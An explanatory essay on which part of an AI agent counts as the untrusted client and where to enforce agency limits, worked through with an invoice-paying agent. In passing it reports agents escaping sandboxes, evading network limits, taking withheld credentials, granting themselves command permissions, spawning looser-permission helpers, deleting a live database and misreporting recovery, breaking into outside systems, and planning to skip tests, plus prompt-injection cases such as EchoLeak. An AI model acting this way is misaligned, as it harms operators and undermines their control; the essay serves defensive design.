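# When the untrusted client is the AI system rather than the user

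## Clients, servers and the parts of an AI agent

Much of computing takes place between two programs, a client and a server. The client, such as a browser or a banking app, runs on the user's machine and sends requests to the server. The server runs on the provider's machine and holds the data worth protecting, such as accounts and prices. Security engineers have a rule that a server must not rely on checks the client makes, because the user controls the client and may want to bypass them.

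AI agents complicate this arrangement. In an agent, a program runs a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model specifies, such as reading a file or paying a bill. The companies that deploy agents set limits on those actions, and the limits have to bind the model regardless of who owns the machine. Engineers wrote the rule about clients with human users in mind, and how much of it applies to agents depends on why it holds for people.

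### The price in the browser

When a customer opens a product page, the shop's server sends the browser a form. Some of its fields are visible, like the box for the quantity. A form can also have hidden fields, which the browser does not display but sends back with the order. Many shop programs have put the price in a hidden field and charged whatever price the browser sent back.

This works as long as the browser returns what it received. But the form is on the customer's computer, where the customer can change anything, including the price. *CAPEC-162*, an entry in the catalogue of attack patterns kept by the American non-profit MITRE, calls the result eShoplifting.

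Adding a check to the page would not stop a customer who means to cheat. Suppose a short script compares the price with the catalogue and refuses to send the form if the two differ. The script also runs on the customer's machine, so anyone who can edit the price can delete the script. The check constrains only customers who leave it alone, and they would have paid the full price anyway. The server can't reliably detect the change because it receives only a message, and a message from an altered page can look exactly like one from an unaltered page.

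Instead, the server can take the item number from the browser and look up the price itself. But only the customer knows how many they want, so the server has to accept that number and check that it makes sense.

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a companion list of software weaknesses, describes the general flaw, in which a server relies on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server. The remedy is to repeat on the server every security check that the client makes. In the entry's main example, a server accepts one command that logs a user in and another that changes the user's address. The official client sends an address change only after a successful login, and the server relies on this order and carries out any address change it receives. The designers have left the client to enforce the order of events, a problem that comes up again with limits that count an agent's steps.

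MITRE points out that client-side checks still have some minor uses. They show an honest customer a typing error immediately, and they save the server a little work. They also help detect intruders, because if the server receives something that its own client should have stopped, somebody has probably tampered with the client.

This problem is not new, and knowing the rule is evidently easier than noticing every place where a design breaks it. Columbia University's *Example*, a teaching slide on hidden fields, cites a February 2000 security alert that listed at least 11 shopping-cart programs that accepted the price sent back by the browser. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-3530* (2025) records a similar flaw in a shopping-cart plugin for WordPress, the website software. The plugin checked one value for price tampering, but the shop displayed the product from another. GCVE's *CWE-602*, a public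 index of reported flaws, lists 285 vulnerabilities under the rule, one of them from October 2026.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The line between the browser and the shop's server is a trust boundary, which means the receiving side checks whatever crosses it before relying on it. The shop's policy, a stated rule about what it permits, is that every customer pays the listed price. The parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold make up the trusted computing base. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) includes hardware and firmware in this base as well as software. In the repaired shop, the base includes the price lookup, the database and the operating system beneath them. In the broken shop, it unintentionally included every customer's browser as well.

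Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of a standard textbook, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat without authorisation is trusted but not trustworthy. Engineers try to have few trusted components because each one adds another way for the policy to fail. Calling a component "untrusted" means only that the security argument does not rely on its good behaviour, though it may behave perfectly.

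Shirey calls a system trustworthy only if someone can validate its behaviour in a convincing way, for instance by formal analysis or code review. Under Anderson's definition, a component could be trustworthy without anyone being able to know it.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that in many agents the model has become a central part of the trusted computing base, although its behaviour is probabilistic and often hard to interpret. A model trained never to do something may still do it, with a probability that depends on the input. If a model that controls access to a resource refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows. Older security designs control access with a deterministic mechanism, such as a reference monitor, which checks every request against the policy before the request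 takes effect.

NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary page from the American standards institute, defines the last term, sandbox, as a tightly controlled environment that lets an untrusted application run with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page used to send to the visitor's browser.

A web shop's check is worthless when it runs on a machine that a dishonest customer owns. A sandbox deals with a different problem, because an applet runs on someone else's machine. The owner can put a check underneath the applet that the applet can't edit, provided the sandbox holds. The value of a local check therefore depends on who controls the machine, and an AI agent involves several machines.

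### From the weights to the product

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model in that loop produces only text. To pay an invoice, for example, it writes a request that other software then acts on. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. A finer division helps with questions of trust, because different parties may run the pieces.

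A request for an action starts in the **weights**, the numbers set during training. Weights are a file and do nothing by themselves. The company that trained the model usually keeps them private, but if it publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can hold a copy.

The **inference server** loads the model's weights, takes in text and calculates what comes next. The model's developer or a cloud provider commonly runs it, but it can also run on the user's own computer. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent can work with a remote service, a local model or any other software that responds to text with text.

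The text then goes to the **harness**, the program around the model. The harness assembles the model's input from instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and the task. It reads the output, passes on any tool request, and appends the result to the messages. Then it calls the model again. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, this repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the number of rounds reaches a maximum. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* also makes the harness responsible for approvals, recording what happened, and recovery after a failure. The company deploying the agent or the model's developer may run the harness, or it may be a program on a user's laptop.

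**Tools** are the programs and services that carry out the agent's requests, such as a calendar, a search engine or a payment system. They often belong to a firm with no connection to the model. Many need credentials, and where those are stored matters a good deal for security.

An agent runs commands and code in the **sandbox**, which has its own files and a restricted connection to the outside. The deploying company may run the sandbox itself or rent it from a hosting firm. Some products separated it from the harness only fairly recently. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agent service began with everything in one container, so code written by the model ran beside the credentials. A prompt injection (text planted in material an agent reads that the model then treats as instructions) could expose those credentials just by getting the model to read its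 own environment. Anthropic considered issuing narrower credentials but noted that this relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with them. It moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where code in the sandbox could not reach them. The measurements it gives for the redesign cover only speed (the median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60%), and the case for better security is based on the new structure.

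OpenAI adopted the same split in an update to the Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reported in April. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* advises developers to assume in their designs that somebody will attempt prompt injection and data theft. Developers can still run the harness inside the sandbox. OpenAI calls this convenient for prototypes but warns that it puts the controlling program and the work the model directs inside one boundary.

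The **product** contains all the other parts. It is the application that a person opens, with its accounts and settings. The vendor runs it, and the customer configures it. In Anthropic's apps, for example, a user can choose whether to always allow each kind of action, require approval for it or block it.

Ownership of the middle parts varies. With the Agents SDK, the customer's application runs the harness. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which OpenAI runs the harness and a program on the customer's machine carries out its commands. With OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, the user can control every part.

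| Arrangement | Inference server | Harness | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK | OpenAI | the customer | the customer or a hosting firm |
| OpenAI's agent service with a self-hosted sandbox | OpenAI | OpenAI | the customer |
| Anthropic's hosted agent service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or infrastructure the customer connects |
| OpenClaw with a local model | the user | the user | the user, if there is one |

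In the self-hosted arrangement, the remote service sends commands and the customer's machine carries them out. Someone who assumed the client was the computer in the customer's office would therefore pick the machine that receives the commands.

### Agency limits and the invoice agent

An agency limit is a restriction on what an agent may do by itself. It can concern the number of steps, the tools, the network, memory or spending. One imaginary agent will serve as the example from here on. A company uses it to deal with suppliers' invoices: it compares each invoice with the order in the accounting system and, if they match, pays through the bank. The company sets these limits:

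- at most 30 actions per task;
- at most $200 in any one payment;
- contact with two named hosts only, the accounting system and the bank's payment service.

Each has a counterpart in published practice, and each needs more care than its wording suggests. For the cap on actions, sample code from OpenAI stops a run after 20 turns. A turn in that system is one response from the model, but a single response can set off a lot of work in the sandbox, so a company that set a limit of 30 turns would not have limited its agent to 30 actions.

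The $200 limit resembles an example from Anthropic, in which the harness of an expenses agent might tell the model to flag anything over $100. Pirch and colleagues found that the agents they studied keep such guidance in text files, which the harness feeds to the model, and that text appearing later in the model's input can override it. The company could enforce the limit more strongly by writing it into the harness's code or asking the bank to refuse larger payments. A cap on each payment could still allow a large total. At one payment per action, the agent could spend $6,000 on a task without breaking any of its limits.

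OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends allowing outbound traffic only to approved endpoints. If OpenAI runs the harness, those endpoints have to include OpenAI's own, or the sandbox could not receive its commands. "Two named hosts" therefore has to mean two hosts for the agent's work, with a separate allowance for the connection to the harness.

Under the web-shop rule, the company would enforce all this on the server's side of the trust boundary, but published guidance differs on which side the model is on. Microsoft's security advice for AG-UI, a protocol that connects applications to agents, follows the classical division, in which the end user is untrusted and the server that runs the agent's logic and tools is trusted. Pirch and colleagues instead treat the model itself as the untrusted user and the harness as the operating system that must keep it in check. Even if the company with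 the invoice agent owned every machine involved, including the one holding the weights, it would still need the $200 limit to hold against the model, so owning the machines doesn't settle which part is the client.

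## Which part of an AI agent is the client?

"Client" can mean the program on the customer's machine or the part of the system that the customer can tamper with. In a web shop, the browser is both. In an AI agent, the two meanings can refer to different parts, and the rule against relying on client-side checks depends on who can tamper with those checks.

The argument for redrawing the line goes like this:

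1. A limit binds a party only if that party cannot alter the check or skip it.
2. Users control their own machines, so when a limit has to bind the user, the location of a check shows whether the user can alter it.
3. An agency limit has to bind the model.
4. The model usually runs on its provider's hardware and acts only through outputs that other software carries out.
5. Location therefore doesn't show which checks the model can alter, and "client side" has to mean whatever the model's outputs can change.

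A limit can influence behaviour without binding it in the strict sense meant here. Anthropic draws this distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt only shape what the model tries to do.

The premise that users control what is on their machines is a rule of thumb. A company can lock a settings file on an employee's laptop, and the employee then can't get around a check by editing that file, even though they have the laptop. Even for people, location was only a shortcut for working out who controls what, and it worked because most customers own their computers.

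*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses eleven real attacks. On the output side, it uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources, including file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored data. A model without such interfaces could not alter any check, whichever machine it ran on.

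A check is on the client side if the model's outputs can change it or can reach the protected resource without passing through it. For example, a harness might check every payment made through it, but if the agent can also reach the bank through a script, it can avoid the check without altering it.

The client side of an agent includes everything the model's outputs can change, even by breaking in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use. This makes the client side harder to identify than it was for the web shop. An engineer can learn who owns a machine from a contract, but has to test what a model's outputs can change, and the answer may be different for the next model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with a limited group of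 users in April 2026, got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of its training episodes to download data that gave it a shortcut on the task.

### Six places to keep a limit

Suppose the company with the invoice agent rents its model from a provider and runs the harness and sandbox itself. The company could put a limit in any of six places.

| Where the limit is | Whose machine | Can the company change it? | Can the model's outputs change it or get round it? |
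|---|---|---|---|
| A trained habit | The provider's | No | Yes, by departing from the habit |
| A line in the system prompt | The company's | Yes | Yes, by departing from the instruction |
| A settings file in the agent's workspace | The company's | Yes | Yes, if the agent can write to the file |
| A counter in the harness | The company's | Yes | Only if the agent can reach the harness or do work that the harness doesn't count |
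| A quota at the provider's API | The provider's | Only within the provider's terms | Only with another key |
| A permission at the payment service | The bank's | Yes, through the bank | Only with another credential |

The oddest case is a trained habit. The provider might train the model never to request a payment above $200, with no other component checking the amount. If an unusual invoice then led the model to request $2,000, the limit would fail without anyone altering anything. This could happen even though the weights, judged by location, are among the safest places in the system, because they are on the provider's hardware, where the company can't edit them and the model normally can't either. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes guardrails inside the model as soft controls that vary between providers and versions.

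A line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts into the model's input, has much the same weakness. The company can rewrite the line at any time, and the model may be unable to edit it. But the line takes effect only through what the model does next, so the model can ignore it without editing it.

A settings file is different because ordinary code reads and enforces it, but the agent may be able to edit the file. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes a flaw found in July 2025 in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could edit the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking the developer, so it could give itself permission to run any command on the developer's machine. A prompt injection could have caused this, or the model could have done it unprompted. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days.

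Amp's permission check would have worked correctly throughout, looking up the command and finding it on the list. The failure was in tamper resistance, the principle that nobody outside the trusted computing base can modify it. The file was in the developer's private settings, outside the project, where most coding agents can't write but Amp could. A year later, Fishbein (2026) reported a similar failure in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business.

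Pirch and colleagues tried to change the configuration of four open-source agents. They succeeded with OpenClaw and with IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, and failed with Nanobot and NemoClaw. NemoClaw builds its configuration into its container image and prevents the agent from modifying that configuration. A less strict safeguard is to ask a person before any change. Claude Code stores many saved approvals in a protected folder inside the project, but it also has a mode that skips all permission prompts, including those for protected folders.

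A counter in the harness could stop the agent after 30 actions. Pirch and colleagues found that in many agents like OpenClaw, the tools, the file access and the core of the agent all run in one trust domain, with no lower layer separating them. In such an agent, the model's text doesn't change the counter directly, but a command from the model might overwrite the counter or the program containing it. In their tests, an attack that wrote to the agent's own core files worked on OpenClaw and failed on the other three agents. Moving the harness to a separate machine protects the counter, though a script that performs a hundred operations may still count as one action.

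The provider enforces its API quota further from the agent, on its own servers, which count requests and refuse any above the quota. Nothing the agent does in the sandbox changes the count. But a cap on calls to the model only limits the cost of running it, and an agent could make a very bad payment on its first call. The quota also applies to a key rather than a model, so an agent with a second key may have a second quota. Anthropic reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview, while working inside the company, sometimes obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them, including some for its own API.

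The payment service is the best place for the $200 limit because every payment has to pass through it, and the agent can send it requests but can't edit its rules. CoSAI recommends putting such limits in the credential and having the service check them on every call.

The rule still has to be right. CoSAI describes a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, but the service restricted only which functions it could call, not whose reservations it could cancel. Similarly, a bank that checked only whether a payment exceeded $200 would refuse $201 to a real supplier and pay $200 to a fraudster.

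### Programs that visited other people's machines

The company in this example wants to restrain only the model. Often there is a second party to worry about. Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that could move between networked computers while running. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) contrasted these with the client/server model, in which messages travel and the code stays where somebody installed it. A mobile agent ran on a host that belonged to someone else, possibly a competitor of its sender.

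They therefore considered agents attacking hosts separately from hosts attacking agents. They listed protecting a host from agents among the easy goals, since the host can refuse access to a resource after considering the agent's author, program, user and state. They listed making a host run an agent correctly as impossible. To the host, the agent is just data, and the sender usually can't check the result, because a sender who already knew the answer would not have needed to send the agent.

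Farmer and colleagues give the example of a program that visits two competing airlines to find a flight. The second airline could raise the first one's fares in the program's memory. Or the first airline could change the number of seats wanted from two to 100, so that the program fills the second airline's plane with false bookings. They concluded that an agent should make its critical decisions on a neutral host. They also expected the agent to make only a reservation, with the customer paying separately, because a program can't safely carry a secret key through machines that other people control. The invoice company does something similar when it lets the payment service make the final decision.

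They also noticed that an honest agent could become harmful if someone corrupted its state. A security program might collect data from a suspect machine and bring it home. If an attacker swapped the two stored addresses, the program would collect data from home and deliver it to the attacker, with no change to its code. Prompt injection is similar because it can redirect a model without changing its weights.

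A language model's weights usually stay with the provider, and only text moves. Distinguishing the two directions of attack is still useful, because a check can stop the model but not the person whose machine the check runs on.

### When the user owns the machine

**Open weights on the user's machine.** Here the user is the host. A developer who publishes weights has no more control over how people run them than the sender of a mobile agent had over an airline's server. The user can rewrite the prompt and the harness, and CoSAI notes that further training can remove a model's guardrails entirely. If the invoice agent ran this way, the permission at the payment service would be the only one of the six limits that still constrained the user.

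The same user might still want to restrain the model, and could do so with a well-isolated harness and sandbox on that one computer. The 30-action counter would then limit the model but not the user, even though every part of the agent ran on a "client machine" in the old sense.

Claude Code can run with its model on a provider's servers and its harness on a developer's laptop. An employer can set restrictions centrally, and each laptop fetches them at startup and then hourly. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* described these restrictions as a client-side control, because a user with administrator rights can modify the program on a device that the employer doesn't manage. If a laptop's first-ever fetch fails, Claude Code starts without the restrictions by default, though an employer can require it to exit instead.

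Anthropic considers settings that the employer installs directly on a managed device more secure, since the operating system can protect the settings file from the user. That protection should also restrain the model, provided the agent's commands run under the user's account and gain no extra rights. But a control that restrains the model doesn't necessarily restrain the user. For example, a sandbox may contain the model effectively even if the user can switch it off.

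A user may want the model to break the limit. For example, a clerk who has no access to the invoice agent's settings and can only type requests can still use the model to reach whatever its outputs can reach. In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape from its sandbox, and it did, though it did not reach the separate system that held its weights.

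The developer therefore has to consider the user and the model as one party. The user may have an account and a motive, and the model may provide technical skill that the user lacks. Training the model to refuse helps. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. But this training doesn't guarantee a refusal, so the developer still needs limits that hold if the model helps the user.

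If the invoice agent asks a supplier's agent for a missing document, the invoice agent is the client in the ordinary sense, and the supplier's agent should check its request. The invoice agent then reads the reply, which could contain a prompt injection, so it should treat the supplier's agent as untrusted too.

The question is harder when an agent starts its own helpers. If every helper gets a new counter, the invoice agent could spend ten of its 30 actions starting ten helpers, and all eleven agents together could take 330 actions without any counter passing 30. Helpers can also have broader permissions than they should. Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview, mostly in earlier versions, occasionally started other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

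CoSAI would give each agent its own verifiable identity, a record of which agent started it, and no more authority than its parent has. Agents need identities because a per-agent limit is of little use if the system can't count them. This is an old problem. Farmer and colleagues thought a system could not reliably distinguish a mobile agent from its clone, because neither could carry a secret key.

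### Whether the harness is simply the server

A sceptic could say that none of this needs a new definition. The model sends requests, and the harness receives them and decides what to do, so the model is the client and the harness is the server. Engineers can then apply the old rule unchanged.

Microsoft likewise advises developers using its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, to treat the arguments that a model supplies to a tool as untrusted, "similar to user input in a web API". They should check that each value has the right type and is within an acceptable range, and compare it with a list of permitted values where possible. This is the right advice for the invoice agent. A payment function that accepts a supplier number and an amount can look up the supplier's bank account itself, just as the repaired web shop looks up its own prices, and refuse any amount above $200.

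The objection is weaker when the agent can run commands. A shop's server doesn't normally run its customers' programs beside the price database, but many harnesses do something close to that. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, observe that even the most capable tools for governing agents run inside the same process trust boundary as the agents they govern. Their example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which offers "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Such a harness receives requests as a server would, but a command it runs for the model may be able to interfere with the harness.

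Commands are also harder to check than amounts. Claude Code can block a command by matching its text, but a differently written command can run the same program without matching the rule. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox for file and network limits that must hold however a command is worded.

A harness can control what the model sees because it writes the model's input. If a Claude Code user forbids a whole tool by name, the program removes the tool from that input, so the model gets no indication that it exists. But when a limit is meant to restrict the user and the harness runs on that user's laptop, the harness can itself be an untrusted client.

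So the old client-server model fits an agent whose harness is out of the AI model's reach and whose tools accept narrow, checkable requests. Engineers have to build the agent that way, and they can't tell whether they have succeeded just by calling the harness a server.

### The model as a user of an operating system

Operating systems are a closer comparison, because they have long kept programs apart on a single machine. The kernel, the core of the system, handles programs' requests for files and other resources, and the hardware helps prevent those programs from writing to the kernel's memory. A program and the check that restrains it can therefore share a computer.

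Pirch and colleagues treat the model as the untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed set of requests a program can make to the kernel. The model's input corresponds to memory, and the agent's files to a disk. The security argument has to hold even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes, just as a kernel has to stay secure when a user is tricked into running a malicious program.

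The agents they examined fall well short of this. None of the four resisted all 16 attacks. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and seven worked on IronClaw. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with two other models, most still worked, which suggests that the weakness is in the agents' design and depends little on the model. The tests mostly used recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. The results therefore show what an attacker could achieve, but give little evidence of how often a model would do such things by itself.

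*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a process (a running program) rather than a user. This choice can affect what the model is allowed to do, because a process on an ordinary computer usually inherits most of the rights of the person who started it. If a clerk may approve payments of up to $10,000, an agent running as the clerk's process could do the same. An agent with its own account could be limited to $200. Comparing the model to a user is therefore better for limiting what it can do, provided the model actually has its own account.

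Treating the model as the client makes it easy to overlook the human users. An agent may serve several people, and they need protection from one another as well as from the model. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, one user could extract data from another user's sessions in all four agents.

In *AgentKernel*, a proposed operating system for agents, Zou and colleagues instead treat incoming material as untrusted and place the model in a protected core, along with its memory and session record. The system still checks the agent's outgoing actions. Both mappings give the same result for the $200 limit, since both put the check outside the model, but they differ over the agent's memory. Pirch and colleagues are mainly concerned with what a manipulated model could do to the rest of the system, while Zou and colleagues also want to protect the model from its surroundings. Their design would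 track where each stored item came from, so that a false instruction from a supplier's invoice could not reappear a month later as something the company had told the agent.

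## What "untrusted" means when said of a model

Engineers who call a model untrusted can mean different failures. Suppose the invoice agent pays $180 into an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The amount is under the $200 limit, so the bank allows it. At least four explanations fit the bank's record equally well.

| Claim about the model | Meaning | Why the $180 went to the wrong account |
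|---|---|---|
| It makes mistakes | It gets the task wrong in a way that serves nobody | It misread a digit |
| Outsiders can steer it | Someone with no authority over the agent determines what it does | A hidden line in the invoice gave a new account number |
| It overreaches | It pursues its assigned task by means nobody authorised | The bank had rejected the supplier's account, so the agent sent the money through a broker to get the invoice settled |
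| It commits sabotage | It works against its operators on purpose | It was moving money out of the company's control |

If the bank paid only accounts that the company had approved, it would have refused all four payments, because that rule doesn't depend on why the model picked the account. Many other safeguards do depend on the reason, so they can work well against one kind of failure while missing another.

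### Mistakes and the Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a freeze, meaning that nobody should change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, Fortune (2025) reported, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data himself.

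A mistake is the most likely explanation, though the public evidence is thin. Nothing suggests that an outsider planted instructions, and deleting the database did not advance the work. The false statement about recovery can also be explained as a mistake, because according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent later produced a confession about panicking and ignoring orders, but this is poor evidence of what happened, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to Lemkin's questioning and had already been wrong about the backups.

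Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and automatic separation of the development and live databases. The separation is the strongest of the three measures because it removes the agent's access to live data.

Rollback alone is often enough for mistakes, because a backup can repair much of the damage they cause, even when there is a lot of it. But someone steering the agent can choose irreversible damage, such as sending the customer list to a stranger. Similarly, running a task twice and comparing the answers catches many random mistakes, but a planted instruction may mislead both runs in the same way.

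### Steering and EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and documents. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider steer the model by email. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), hidden instructions in a message led the model to reveal private information without any action by the user. The public record of the flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it became public, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

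Even in a case this well known, outsiders can't say what went wrong inside the model. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

A company can defend against steering without knowing the answer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that when a model reads text from some party, its permissions drop to what that party would have. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do no more with the user's files than the stranger could, even if it followed instructions in the email. The rule came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon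 Willison and Baibhav Bista.

This rule doesn't help if the model oversteps while reading only its own company's text. No outsider is involved, so its permissions never drop.

### Telling overreach from sabotage

A model can overreach without an attacker. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks and that nobody outside was directing them.

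An agent overreaches in order to complete its task, so overreach usually starts with an obstacle. A company can look for those obstacles in testing and remove them, or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck. If the invoice agent could mark a payment as failed and pass it to a clerk, it would have less reason to look for a broker. The company could also have a second copy of the model review each payment.

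Neither measure is enough to prevent sabotage. A model working against the company might behave well in tests and wait for a better opportunity, and a second copy might share its aim and approve the payment. "On purpose" here means that the model's behaviour consistently serves an outcome its operators oppose, even when the task and circumstances change. It does not have to imply a human kind of mind. Neither the Replit deletion nor the OpenAI incident establishes such a pattern.

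One action will rarely settle which of the two it was, because both can produce the same payment to the same broker. Investigators would learn more by running the case again with something changed:

- They could unblock the supplier's account. An overreaching agent should now mostly pay the supplier directly, while a saboteur might still prefer the broker.
- They could arrange things so that using the broker makes the agent fail its task. Overreach should then stop, because it no longer achieves anything.
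- They could assign unrelated tasks and see whether money still moves in the same direction.

Concealment is weaker evidence of sabotage than it looks, because an agent that cheats to complete a task may hide the cheating to avoid failing. Hiding something unrelated to any assigned task would point more strongly to sabotage. All these tests assume that the model does not recognise them as tests.

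Investigators need good records to rerun an incident. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs, the exact version and settings of the model, and the code around it. In serious cases, they would also have developers give investigators access to the model itself. These records can be deleted quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it stored nothing.

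The records may include the model's reasoning trace, which many models write out before they act. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace doesn't always match the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. A trace that sets out a plan to harm the company is therefore fairly strong evidence, but the absence of such a plan proves little.

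### Hardy's confused deputy

Outsiders could steer programs long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, which Hardy called a nearly true story. It took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and involved a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run.

1. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language, and wrote them to a file in its own directory.
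2. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.
3. The billing records were in the same directory, where an ordinary customer could not write.
4. Any customer could ask the compiler to save debugging output and could name the file to save it in. One customer gave the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission and agreed.
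6. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had done what the customer asked, and the operating system had applied its rule correctly. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permissions for the customer's files and its own permission for the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to apply. As a deputy for two parties, it used authority from one while doing work for the other.

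Checking file names would not have fixed this. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, since customers had good reasons to save output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every file in its own directory, because some people had legitimate access to files there. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare first added a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

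Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, so the compiler could not write there on that customer's behalf.

Prompt injection fits this story well up to a point. The invoice agent has the authority to make payments for the company, and it handles material from suppliers, who don't. If a line in an invoice causes a payment, the supplier has used the company's permission, much as the customer used the compiler's. In EchoLeak, the sender of an email could likewise use Copilot's access to the recipient's data.

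Tymshare's compiler received a file name in a place meant for file names, and its programmers knew that any name there came from the customer. They lacked only a way to attach the right permission to it. A language model, by contrast, receives the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the invoice as outside material, but the model can't reliably tell whose authority an instruction carries and may still follow instructions inside the invoice.

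David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and contrasts it with a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text from the form separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation inside it, and David C thinks there may never be one.

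Telling the model to ignore all outside instructions would be a poor substitute, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. In another of their examples, a user asks for a summary of one problem report in a software project. The agent finds that the problem depends on another one and decides to summarise both, which is probably what the user wanted. They think this differs from prompt injection in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but an agent often has trouble identifying the source.

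Capabilities can still help, depending on what chooses among them. Suppose the invoice agent held a separate capability for paying each approved supplier. A planted instruction could not send money to an unknown account, but it could still cause the model to pay the wrong supplier. In Hardy's design, the compiler's ordinary code made that choice, and a customer couldn't alter it. The harness could likewise make the choice by giving the agent only the capability for the supplier whose invoice it is processing. The agent could still pay too much if the invoice gave a false amount, since false data can mislead a model without containing any instructions.

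### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a different comparison in October 2026. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argued that companies should treat the most advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. These reasons correspond to mistakes and steering. His remedy is for companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, which would also cover overreach and sabotage.

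A web shop can keep its customers out of the back office, but a company has to give its employees access to things they could damage, or they can't do their jobs. An invoice agent is like an employee in this respect, because it would be useless without access to the company's money.

Companies manage employees by giving each one an identity and limited permissions, and by recording what they do. Nadella wants companies to manage models the same way, with the controls outside the model. The business adviser Mark Neely similarly points out that a bank does not automatically give an analyst signing rights on the treasury account, however brilliant the analyst is. Ability and authority are separate questions, and Neely complains in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (2026) that most companies using AI settle both with a single click.

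Those measures transfer easily because, unlike other measures, they don't depend much on what the insider is like. Nadella's essay discusses audit and a form of separation of duties, but leaves out vetting and deterrence.

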